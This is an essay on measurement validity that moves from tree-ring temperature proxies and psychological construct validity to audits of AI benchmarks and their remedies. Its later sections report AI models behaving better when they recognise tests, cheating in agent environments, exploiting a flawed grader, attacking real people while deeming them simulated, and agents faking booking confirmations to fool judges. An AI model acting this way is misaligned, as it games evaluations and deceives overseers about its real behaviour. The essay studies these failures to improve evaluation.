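Using data from 314 sites, Keith Briffa and colleagues reported in 1998 that wood density across the Northern Hemisphere had fallen behind measured temperatures since the 1960s. Kunz, Torbenson and colleagues (2026), in *Exorcizing Divergence in Tree-Ring Density Along the Rocky Mountains*, note that the regional averages of ring width and density were too low by more than one standard deviation, and in some cases by more than two. The mismatch was mainly in the long-term trend and less in year-to-year changes.

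This *divergence problem* casts doubt on temperatures inferred from tree rings for earlier centuries, but not on recent warming, which thermometers recorded. If density stopped rising above 12 °C, for example, summers of 12 °C and 14 °C would produce equally dense wood, and a warm medieval period would look cooler than it was. Researchers have suggested several causes, including drought, a limit to how much extra warmth helps a tree, and pollution that blocks sunlight. The divergence arose without anyone gaming the measure or offering rewards based on it. If the trees had stopped responding to unusual warmth, this would be what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure.

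Kunz and colleagues sampled at least 50 living trees at each of nine sites along the Rocky Mountains in 2022 and 2023. When they processed the samples as Briffa had, the tree record was more than 1 °C too low by 2020. They then changed the processing. The table shows how far the trend in the tree record fell short of the trend in maximum temperatures between 1951 and 2020.

| Processing | Northern sites | Southern sites |
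|---|---|---|
| Briffa's age curve, April to September temperatures | 1.49 °C | 1.14 °C |
| New age curve, same months | 0.90 °C | 0.38 °C |
| New age curve, best months for each site | 0.33 °C | 0.12 °C |

Most of the divergence at these sites came from the processing. If a tree has spent much of its life in a warming climate, fitting a curve to its record to remove the effect of age can also remove part of the warming. Briffa's six-month season was also too long. The best season was May to August in the far north and August alone at the two southernmost sites. Using more trees of mixed ages made only a small difference.

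Choosing the processing that best matches thermometer readings risks bringing back Chang's circle, because researchers can't test a record against the same temperatures they used to tune it. Kunz and colleagues partly avoided this by scaling the records on the years 1893 to 1950 only and choosing the best months from year-to-year changes, which contain little information about the long-term trend. The new age curve is more open to the objection, since its main advantage is that it fits the warming better.

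In the south, density matched the temperature trend better, but its year-to-year link with temperature weakened from the 1960s, and in the combined southern record that link was not statistically significant for part of the 1980s and 1990s. This is the more serious problem, because any two series that rise over the same decades will have similar trends, which makes the year-to-year link a harder test. The errors increasingly followed drought, so rings there now reflect dryness as well as warmth. *Reconciling the community with a concept*, a paper on the assumptions of tree-ring research, argues that unstable relationships of this kind reflect our incomplete understanding of how trees grow. In Tal's terms, the model left out something that affects the indication.

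A good fit to tree rings doesn't show which model to use. SpaceDaily's *Uncertainties in tree ring based climate reconstructions probed* describes a reconstruction of summer temperatures in northern Sweden from 1496 to 1912, based on 121 Scots pines. Competing models fitted the rings equally well but gave substantially different temperatures.

In *Paleoclimate Proxy Data*, a 2022 talk, the philosopher Alisa Bokulich concludes that scientists should validate proxy data in several ways and keep several versions that they have processed differently. They should also ask whether the data are adequate for a particular purpose, instead of whether they are good in general. Bokulich and Parker apply this to a reconstruction of global temperature over the past 11,300 years. The researchers who built it wanted to know how unusual recent warmth is, but their method smoothed out short warm periods. They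 ran the method on artificial data to estimate how much variation it had missed. They had first found that recent temperatures were higher than in about 82% of the period, and the correction reduced this to 72%. The smoothing would matter much less to someone who wanted only the slow trend.

In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) objects that this standard can be hard to apply when one group produces the data and another uses them. Kunz and colleagues had a similar difficulty with tree-ring data. They couldn't fully explain why one of Briffa's sites outperformed their own nearby site, partly because the coordinates in the shared archive don't match the recorded elevation.

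Bokulich also thinks that disagreement between measures is valuable. Her paper *Calibration, Coherence, and Consilience in Radiometric Measures of Geologic Time* describes two ways of dating rocks by radioactive decay, which gave different dates for events such as the Permian mass extinction. Geologists chose to keep the methods independent and look for the cause, and what they learned helped them refine both. If they had instead adjusted one method to match the other, later agreement between the two would have been little evidence that the dates were right.

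### Construct validity

Psychologists face the problem of nomic measurement whenever they test intelligence, anxiety or reading ability. A test's *construct validity* is the degree to which it measures the property it is meant to measure. People who audit tests of AI systems have borrowed the term from psychology. Suppose a school's average score on a reading test rises by ten points in a year. The main accounts of construct validity differ on what else must be true before we can say that the pupils read better.

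Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955 for properties that have no agreed standard to check a test against. They proposed testing the measure together with a theory of how the property should relate to test scores, behaviour and other properties. A theory of reading ability might predict that better readers learn more from textbooks and cope better with unfamiliar stories. The ten points count as better reading only if these abilities also improve as predicted. Kentucky's reading gains failed a check of this kind when scores on the national test didn't rise.

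Cronbach and Meehl recognised that a prediction may fail because the test does not measure the property, because the theory is wrong, or because the study was badly designed. A defender of a test can therefore always blame something else, as a coherentist can when nobody has listed the "other things" that must be equal.

In 1959 Donald Campbell, who later wrote about the corruption of social indicators, and Donald Fiske pointed out that two scores may correlate only because researchers obtained them in the same way. They recommended measuring at least two traits by at least two methods. For example, a researcher might measure both anxiety and shyness by each of two methods.

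| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Anxiety by questionnaire, anxiety by teachers' ratings | 0.3 |
| Anxiety by questionnaire, shyness by questionnaire | 0.6 |
| Anxiety by questionnaire, shyness by teachers' ratings | 0.2 |

Two measures of anxiety should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a measure of shyness. Here the strongest correlation is between the anxiety questionnaire and the shyness questionnaire, perhaps because some pupils agree with almost any statement. By the same standard, if the school's pupils have become better readers, they should also do better when they read aloud to a teacher. If their multiple-choice arithmetic scores rose as much as their reading scores, they may have become better at multiple-choice tests, though good teaching could also have improved both subjects.

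These checks mostly use correlations across people at one time, which don't show what happens when one person's score changes. For example, better readers may have larger vocabularies, but memorising the test's word list doesn't make a pupil a better reader. The psychologists Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden made this point about psychological models in 2003, and Baker and Kramer made a similar one about clinical markers the same year.

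Samuel Messick, whose 1989 account greatly influenced educational testing, held that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, so a test could be valid for one use and not another. Messick also counted the consequences of testing as evidence, especially when harm occurred because the test left out part of the property or picked up something irrelevant. On this view, once the state starts paying schools for high reading scores, someone has to show again that a rise still means better reading, and check what teachers stopped teaching to achieve it. This comes closest to building Goodhart's law into the definition of validity. The drawback is that it treats whether a test measures reading and whether people should use it as one question, even though using a thermometer to do harm does not make it less accurate.

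Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a much simpler definition. A test is valid for a property if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They pointed out that bathroom scales don't measure height, even though height and weight correlate strongly. By this definition, the school's ten-point gain measures an improvement in reading only if better reading produced it.

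But a higher score on a test that is valid in this sense doesn't always mean more of the property. The definition allows scores to have other causes, so scores on a valid reading test can still rise because of coaching, just as a good thermometer's reading rises if we hold the bulb in a warm hand. The definition also doesn't require the score to rise with the property. Differences in temperature cause differences in the volume of water, so a water thermometer satisfies the definition even between 0 and 4 °C, where its reading falls as the temperature rises. To interpret a change in the score, we also need to know how the property produces the score and what else affects it, which Tal's models describe.

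### Does validation amount to checking correlations?

Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron argued in 2016 that the practice of construct validation falls short of the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Alexandrova accepts that validation is justified in principle, because it tests whether a measure fits what we know about the property. But psychologists who measure happiness and well-being often avoid theorising about them and rely on what respondents ordinarily believe, so validation becomes a narrow technical exercise. For example, three happiness questionnaires could correlate well but all measure cheerfulness instead. Without a theory of how happiness differs from cheerfulness, nobody would look for the evidence that could separate them.

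Regnault made progress in thermometry by deliberately avoiding theories of heat, and the theory that corrected his instrument came later. Psychologists could reply that they are at the same early stage. Tal doubts that questionnaires can improve in this way, partly because ethical judgements affect what counts as well-being. People also already agreed in most cases about which of two things was hotter, but they may not agree about whether a calm life is happier than an exciting one.

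Another reply is strict *operationalism*, which defines a property as whatever a given procedure measures. A higher score then means a higher level of the property by definition, so the guarantee that the measure tracks its target is trivial. The philosopher Elina Vessonen defends a moderate version for psychology and argues that it is compatible with a cautious belief that the properties are real. Borsboom's definition instead requires the property to cause the answers people give. This addresses the complaint about correlations, but nobody can yet describe in detail how happiness produces those answers.

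Psychologists also use statistical models to test their questionnaires. In the *Rasch model*, the probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between a person's ability and the difficulty of the question:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty.

When ability and difficulty are measured on a natural logarithmic scale, someone whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering it correctly. If the model holds, greater ability raises the chance of success on every question and so raises the expected score, though a weaker pupil can still score higher by luck. But the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a good fit doesn't establish what the ability is. A mathematics test made up of long written problems might fit the model very well but mostly measure reading.

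The psychologist Joel Michell objects that psychologists assume properties such as intelligence are quantities without seriously testing the assumption. Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that fitting models like Rasch's tests it indirectly. Even if Michell is right, it could still be guaranteed that the target rises whenever the measure does, since that requires only that levels of the target can be ordered.

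Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt think concepts such as poverty and social exclusion have too many sides for a single scale to capture without losing part of their meaning. Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016) propose a three-stage theory of measurement for the social sciences and medicine: saying what the concept covers, choosing a way to represent it, and designing procedures to match. If a family's income rises while its housing gets worse, a poverty index can go up or down depending on the weights its designers chose. To judge whether the index tracks poverty, one must first decide whether the family has become poorer. For such cases, Cartwright and Runhardt recommend either reporting several measures side by side or using different measures for different purposes.

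## Audits of tests used to evaluate AI systems

Researchers who test language models for "reasoning" or "safety" have to define those words before they choose what to count, just as the designers of a poverty index have to define poverty. Their tests are called *benchmarks*. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a scoring rule that together represent some property of interest. In GSM8K, for example, the property is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve word problems from school mathematics, and an answer earns a point only if it exactly matches the correct one.

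If a new model scores 90% on GSM8K and an old one 80%, people usually infer that the new model reasons better. Developers also use such scores to decide which changes to a model to keep, so a benchmark is a proxy as well as a measure.

Bean and colleagues examined how much support there is for inferring a property of an AI system from its benchmark score. From 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences up to 2024, they selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and 29 experts reviewed them. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the property they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured the property, and 16.0% used statistical tests or reported the uncertainty in the scores. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

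The review counts what papers reported, so a benchmark could be valid even if no paper argued that it was. Many of the ratings were also judgement calls. Two experts rating the same paper agreed only moderately, at a level equivalent to about 76% agreement on a yes-or-no question.

In their review, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics but are more doubtful about its use as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. A model could raise its score just by making fewer multiplication errors. They point out a similar problem with benchmarks that reuse exams in which pupils may not use calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger ones.

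### Publishing the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site gives each model a strength, π, such that the probability of model A beating model B is π_A / (π_A + π_B). A model with a strength of 3 should therefore beat one with a strength of 1 three times out of four. It converts these strengths into scores and ranks the models.

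*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests and found that a few companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models.

To see how this could affect a score, they submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap. But a company that publishes the highest of many scores benefits from this kind of chance. If the margins are the usual 95% confidence intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

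Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that the effect disappears as new votes come in. This is true of the part that comes from luck. If luck has put a model's score 20 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 3,000 votes will reduce the excess to 5 points on average.

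More votes don't help if the company has picked the version that Arena's users like best and that version is no better at anything else. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model on different amounts of data from the site. With none, the model beat a rival on 23.5% of the questions in ArenaHard, a fixed set of difficult requests from Arena users. With 70% Arena data it won 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that a language model, not people, judges the answers. There could also be an innocent explanation, as there could for the gap between Kentucky's two tests, since a model can get better at answering open requests without knowing more. Still, anyone who took the doubled win rate for a general improvement would have been wrong. (Several of the researchers work for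 Cohere, which competes on the site, as they acknowledge.)

Outsiders rarely know how many versions of a model a company has tried. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many hidden attempts would make chance a plausible explanation for a published lead. The number depends on how similar the versions are, because near-copies mostly get the same questions right, which makes a large lead by luck less likely. In the paper's examples, the lead needed to make chance implausible is as large for 27 related versions as for 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

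They also applied the method to another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Of 394 claims that a model was better than the one just below it, 391 lacked statistical support, even assuming nobody had selected anything. First place alone is therefore often weak evidence that a model is better than the runner-up. The result doesn't cast doubt on a lead of a hundred places, because neighbours in a ranking are the hardest models to tell apart.

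### Leaked questions

A model can also score highly because its training text contained the test. Researchers can detect this by giving the model a new test that matches the old one. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem and has memorised the answers to 30% of the problems in a public test. It will score 72% on that test (the 30% it has memorised plus 60% of the rest) but only 60% on the new one. Improving the model's ability to solve such problems would raise both scores, while leaking more of the public test's answers into its training text would raise only the first.

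The comparison requires new problems that are as hard as the old ones. Researchers can check this by giving both sets to people, or to models trained before the old test came out.

To build MaxxBench, Lo and Lo took 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark, changed the requirements or the starting code, and updated the solutions and checks to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeats their comparison with two models. Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks but 68.0% of the modified ones, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The paper suggests that the models had become too closely fitted to the familiar tasks, which can happen without any leak if developers train on similar examples. But the modified tasks may also be harder, and neither model is known to be free of such fitting, so we can't tell how much of the drop each cause explains. Kimi scored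 higher on both versions, so the original test ranked these two models correctly even if it overstated their abilities.

The same paper has more direct evidence about *base models*, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further to act as assistants. The researchers gave four of them some solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers, and in one case reproduced the misspelling "examble" from the original. Over many such runs, it recited 96% of the programming test HumanEval, 85% of the science test OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K.

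The researchers then recalculated the models' average scores on 20 benchmarks, marking every recited question wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Recited questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. This is strong evidence of a leak, but it doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four, because the correction also removes credit for questions it could have answered anyway. If we leave out the recited questions instead of marking them wrong, ERNIE gets about 97% of the remaining OpenBookQA questions and 86% of the remaining GSM8K questions right, close to its original scores of 98.6% and 91.2%. We would need new questions to tell whether ERNIE can answer such questions without having seen them, or whether the remaining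 questions leaked too and it didn't happen to recite them.

Leaks seem to matter most on hard tasks, where a model is least likely to succeed without them. *BenchChecker* (2026) examines the ten leading systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. When its researchers excluded the tasks they judged contaminated, success rates fell by more than a fifth on tasks in the one-to-four-hour category and by less than a tenth on shorter ones.

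### Faulty questions

Some benchmarks mark correct answers wrong. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes how OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including automatic checks that rejected working solutions. The share is high partly because OpenAI audited only tasks the model had trouble with. But the 82 flawed tasks still make up 16% of the whole benchmark, so even a perfect programmer might have scored well below 100%.

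SWE-Bench Pro, the intended successor, had similar problems. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking suspected faults in the 731 public tasks. They and their colleagues discarded 89 tasks and repaired 391, about two-thirds of the total.

Faults in tests can also raise scores. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) cites two audits of the original SWE-bench, which found that many supposedly solved tasks either gave away the solution or had checks too weak to detect a wrong one. Success rates fell by more than half when those tasks were removed. Errors in both directions can distort comparisons over time, because weak checks can make poor early models look good, while overly strict checks can make good later models appear to have stopped improving.

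### The same model in two setups

A benchmark score also depends on the *setup*: the instructions a model receives, the tools it can use, how many attempts it gets, and the program that passes it information and carries out its commands. In the original GSM8K experiments, for example, the model had a calculator. Bean and colleagues recommend building the arithmetic into the benchmark's scoring instead, so that scores don't depend on whether a tester supplied a calculator.

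Suppose a model scores 100% on a test in a setup adapted to it and 70% in the standard setup. Both scores are correct, but the higher one is more useful to someone who will run the model in a similar setup, and the lower one is better for comparing it with other models tested in the standard setup. People get confused when they compare scores from different setups. Another model that scored 80% in the standard setup would look worse than this one if compared with its 100%, even though it did better in the same setup.

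*SWE-rebench* (2025) runs every model five times on the same 294 programming tasks, with the same instructions and supporting program. This makes the comparison fairer, though the setup may still suit some models better than others. A uniform setup can also test skills unrelated to the target. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require answers in a structured format, so a model may lose points for formatting even when its reasoning is right.

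### Models that recognise a test

Language models may behave better when they recognise a test, as people do when they know an inspector is watching. But a model can also recognise a test and behave as it would anywhere else, so evaluators need to know whether recognising the test changes its behaviour.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses how Anthropic tried to find this out for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal activity during its behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, they judged that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how large the influence was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

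In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested whether two of Anthropic's models would cheat less if told they were being benchmarked. Both models had an obvious opportunity to cheat, and the only change between runs was whether the instructions began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This sentence reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. If the result holds more widely, a low rate of cheating on a recognisable benchmark is weak evidence of how the newer model behaves elsewhere. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed grading system when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task.

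Models differ in how often they recognise tests, which can distort comparisons between them. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes a study in which Kimi K2.6 recognised a safety test and adjusted its responses 60% of the time, and GLM 5.1 did so 39% of the time. Suppose two models with these rates both misbehave in 30% of the cases they take to be real and never in those they recognise as tests. The first would misbehave in 12% of the test cases and the second in 18%, so the first would look safer even though both would misbehave equally often in real use.

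Models can also mistake real situations for tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that a model which had attacked real people during a security evaluation often reasoned, without good grounds, that those people were simulated.

### Judges that pass fluent failures

Many tasks have no answer key, so researchers often use one language model to judge another's work. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) studies a mistake these judges tend to make. For example, an AI agent may identify a customer, explain its plan and politely confirm a booking that never went through. A judge that reads only the conversation may count this as a success.

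Researchers measured how often a small model wrongly passed failed attempts at a customer-service test by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one. Using general judging criteria, the model passed 17.3% of the failed attempts. The researchers then developed new criteria from attempts whose true outcomes they knew, and the rate fell to 11.5%. The difference is only three attempts, apparently 6 wrongly passed out of 52 instead of 9. If the two sets of criteria were equally good, chance would produce a split this one-sided about a quarter of the time, so there is little evidence yet that the new criteria are better.

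The 17.3% of failures that the judge passes matters more, because it can inflate an agent's reported success rate. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time, and the judge passes all its successes and 17.3% of its failures, the reported rate is 42%. If a developer then trains the agent on the judge's verdicts and it learns only to write more convincing confirmations, the judge might pass 40% of the failures. The reported rate would rise to 58% even though the agent made no more bookings. Optimising a learned reward can go wrong for the same reason.

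### Evidence that the scores mean something

Despite these faults, different benchmarks often rank models similarly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave seven models a range of tests. CVE-Bench and Cybench test skill in attacking computer systems, while SWE-bench Verified tests skill in repairing ordinary software. The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Model | CVE-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench |
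|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 63.0 | 73.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 56.2 | 40.0 |
| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 42.6 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 54.8 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 44.6 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 16.7 |

CVE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified put 19 of the 21 pairs of models in the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Such close agreement would be surprising if the scores were mostly a product of each test's own faults.

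Such agreement is evidence that better models generally score higher, but not that each test measures the skill it is named for. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, the two hacking tests should agree with each other more than either does with a test of software repair. Instead, the correlation between CVE-Bench and Cybench is lower, at 0.79. With seven models this could easily be chance, but it is also what we would see if all three tests mostly measured one broad ability. A shared fault could also produce agreement. ERNIE had memorised large parts of tests in programming, science and mathematics, so its scores in all three would have risen together.

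*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cites research which found that models that are better at compressing text, which amounts to predicting it, tend to score higher on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. The paper proposes testing prediction on newly published text, because a developer can't tune a model to text that hasn't been written yet.

There is also evidence that gains carry over to work outside the tests. Kimi-K3.1-Pro still solved 68% of the programming tasks after Lo and Lo altered them, so most of its success did not depend on the exact originals. Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that machines will never have general intelligence, accept that language models are "very effective and efficient" in software engineering if people carefully review the output. They use benchmark audits to reject the claim that models are acquiring general abilities. But a flawed test is also weak evidence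 that an ability is missing, and some of the flaws they cite made models look worse than they were.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) takes the more moderate view that a score's value as evidence depends on the test's age, how widely its questions have spread and how difficult they are. Once most models get nearly everything right, the few hard questions that have not leaked provide most of the remaining information.

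### Which remedy addresses which failure

The main remedies deal with different failures, so a benchmark usually needs more than one.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden or renewed questions | Leaked answers | Developers tune models to the style of the test |
| Several unlike measures | Quirks of a single test | One fault raises all the scores |
| Checks against outcomes | Fluent failures | The check is slow, costly or itself faulty |
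| Limits on selection | Lucky winners | The chosen version suits only the test |

Test designers have to hide the questions from the beginning because, as *M-GATE* (2026) notes, researchers can sometimes detect contamination but can't undo it. M-GATE is a language benchmark that publishes its rankings and a few examples but keeps the real questions private. This prevents other researchers from fully reproducing the results or looking for faulty questions like those engineers found in SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks.

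Test makers who regularly replace their questions can make the old ones public. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether models had already seen public questions by hiding one answer option in multiple-choice questions and asking three leading models to fill it in. The models succeeded much less often with newly generated questions than with those from older public tests, which suggests that they had seen some of the older ones. But Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests Chatbot Arena sent them in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025, so a company with access to one month's requests has a head start on the next month's.

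Combining different kinds of measures helps only if they would fail for different reasons. Two multiple-choice tests taken from the same websites may both leak into a model's training data, but a leak can't raise the model's score on text written after it was trained. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies Campbell and Fiske's approach to 56 benchmarks.

Checking outcomes is expensive, but researchers can do it for a sample and use the result to correct the rest. If a judge passes every success and a share f of the failures, then

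true success rate = (reported rate − f) / (1 − f).

With a reported rate of 42% and f at 17.3%, this recovers the true 30%. The sample has to be recent because f rises once the developer has trained the agent to score well with the judge. The old figure would then turn a reported 58% into an estimated success rate of 49%, which is too high.

To limit selection, Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score, including those from private tests, and cap the number of versions a company can test at once, for example at three. With a margin of error of 20 points, the highest score among three identical models would be about 8 points too high on average, compared with 20 points among 27. Arena chose a milder rule. If a company tests more than ten versions in parallel, the winner's score remains "provisional" until the model receives 2,000 votes after release. This corrects for luck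 without restricting how companies develop their models, but they can still keep whichever version Arena's voters prefer.

None of these four remedies stops a model from recognising a test, since even a new and secret question can look like a test question. Evaluators can repeat peralice's experiment and measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told about the test. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think the situation is simulated. Good behaviour in such a situation is weaker evidence, because a model that behaves well only during tests would also behave well there.
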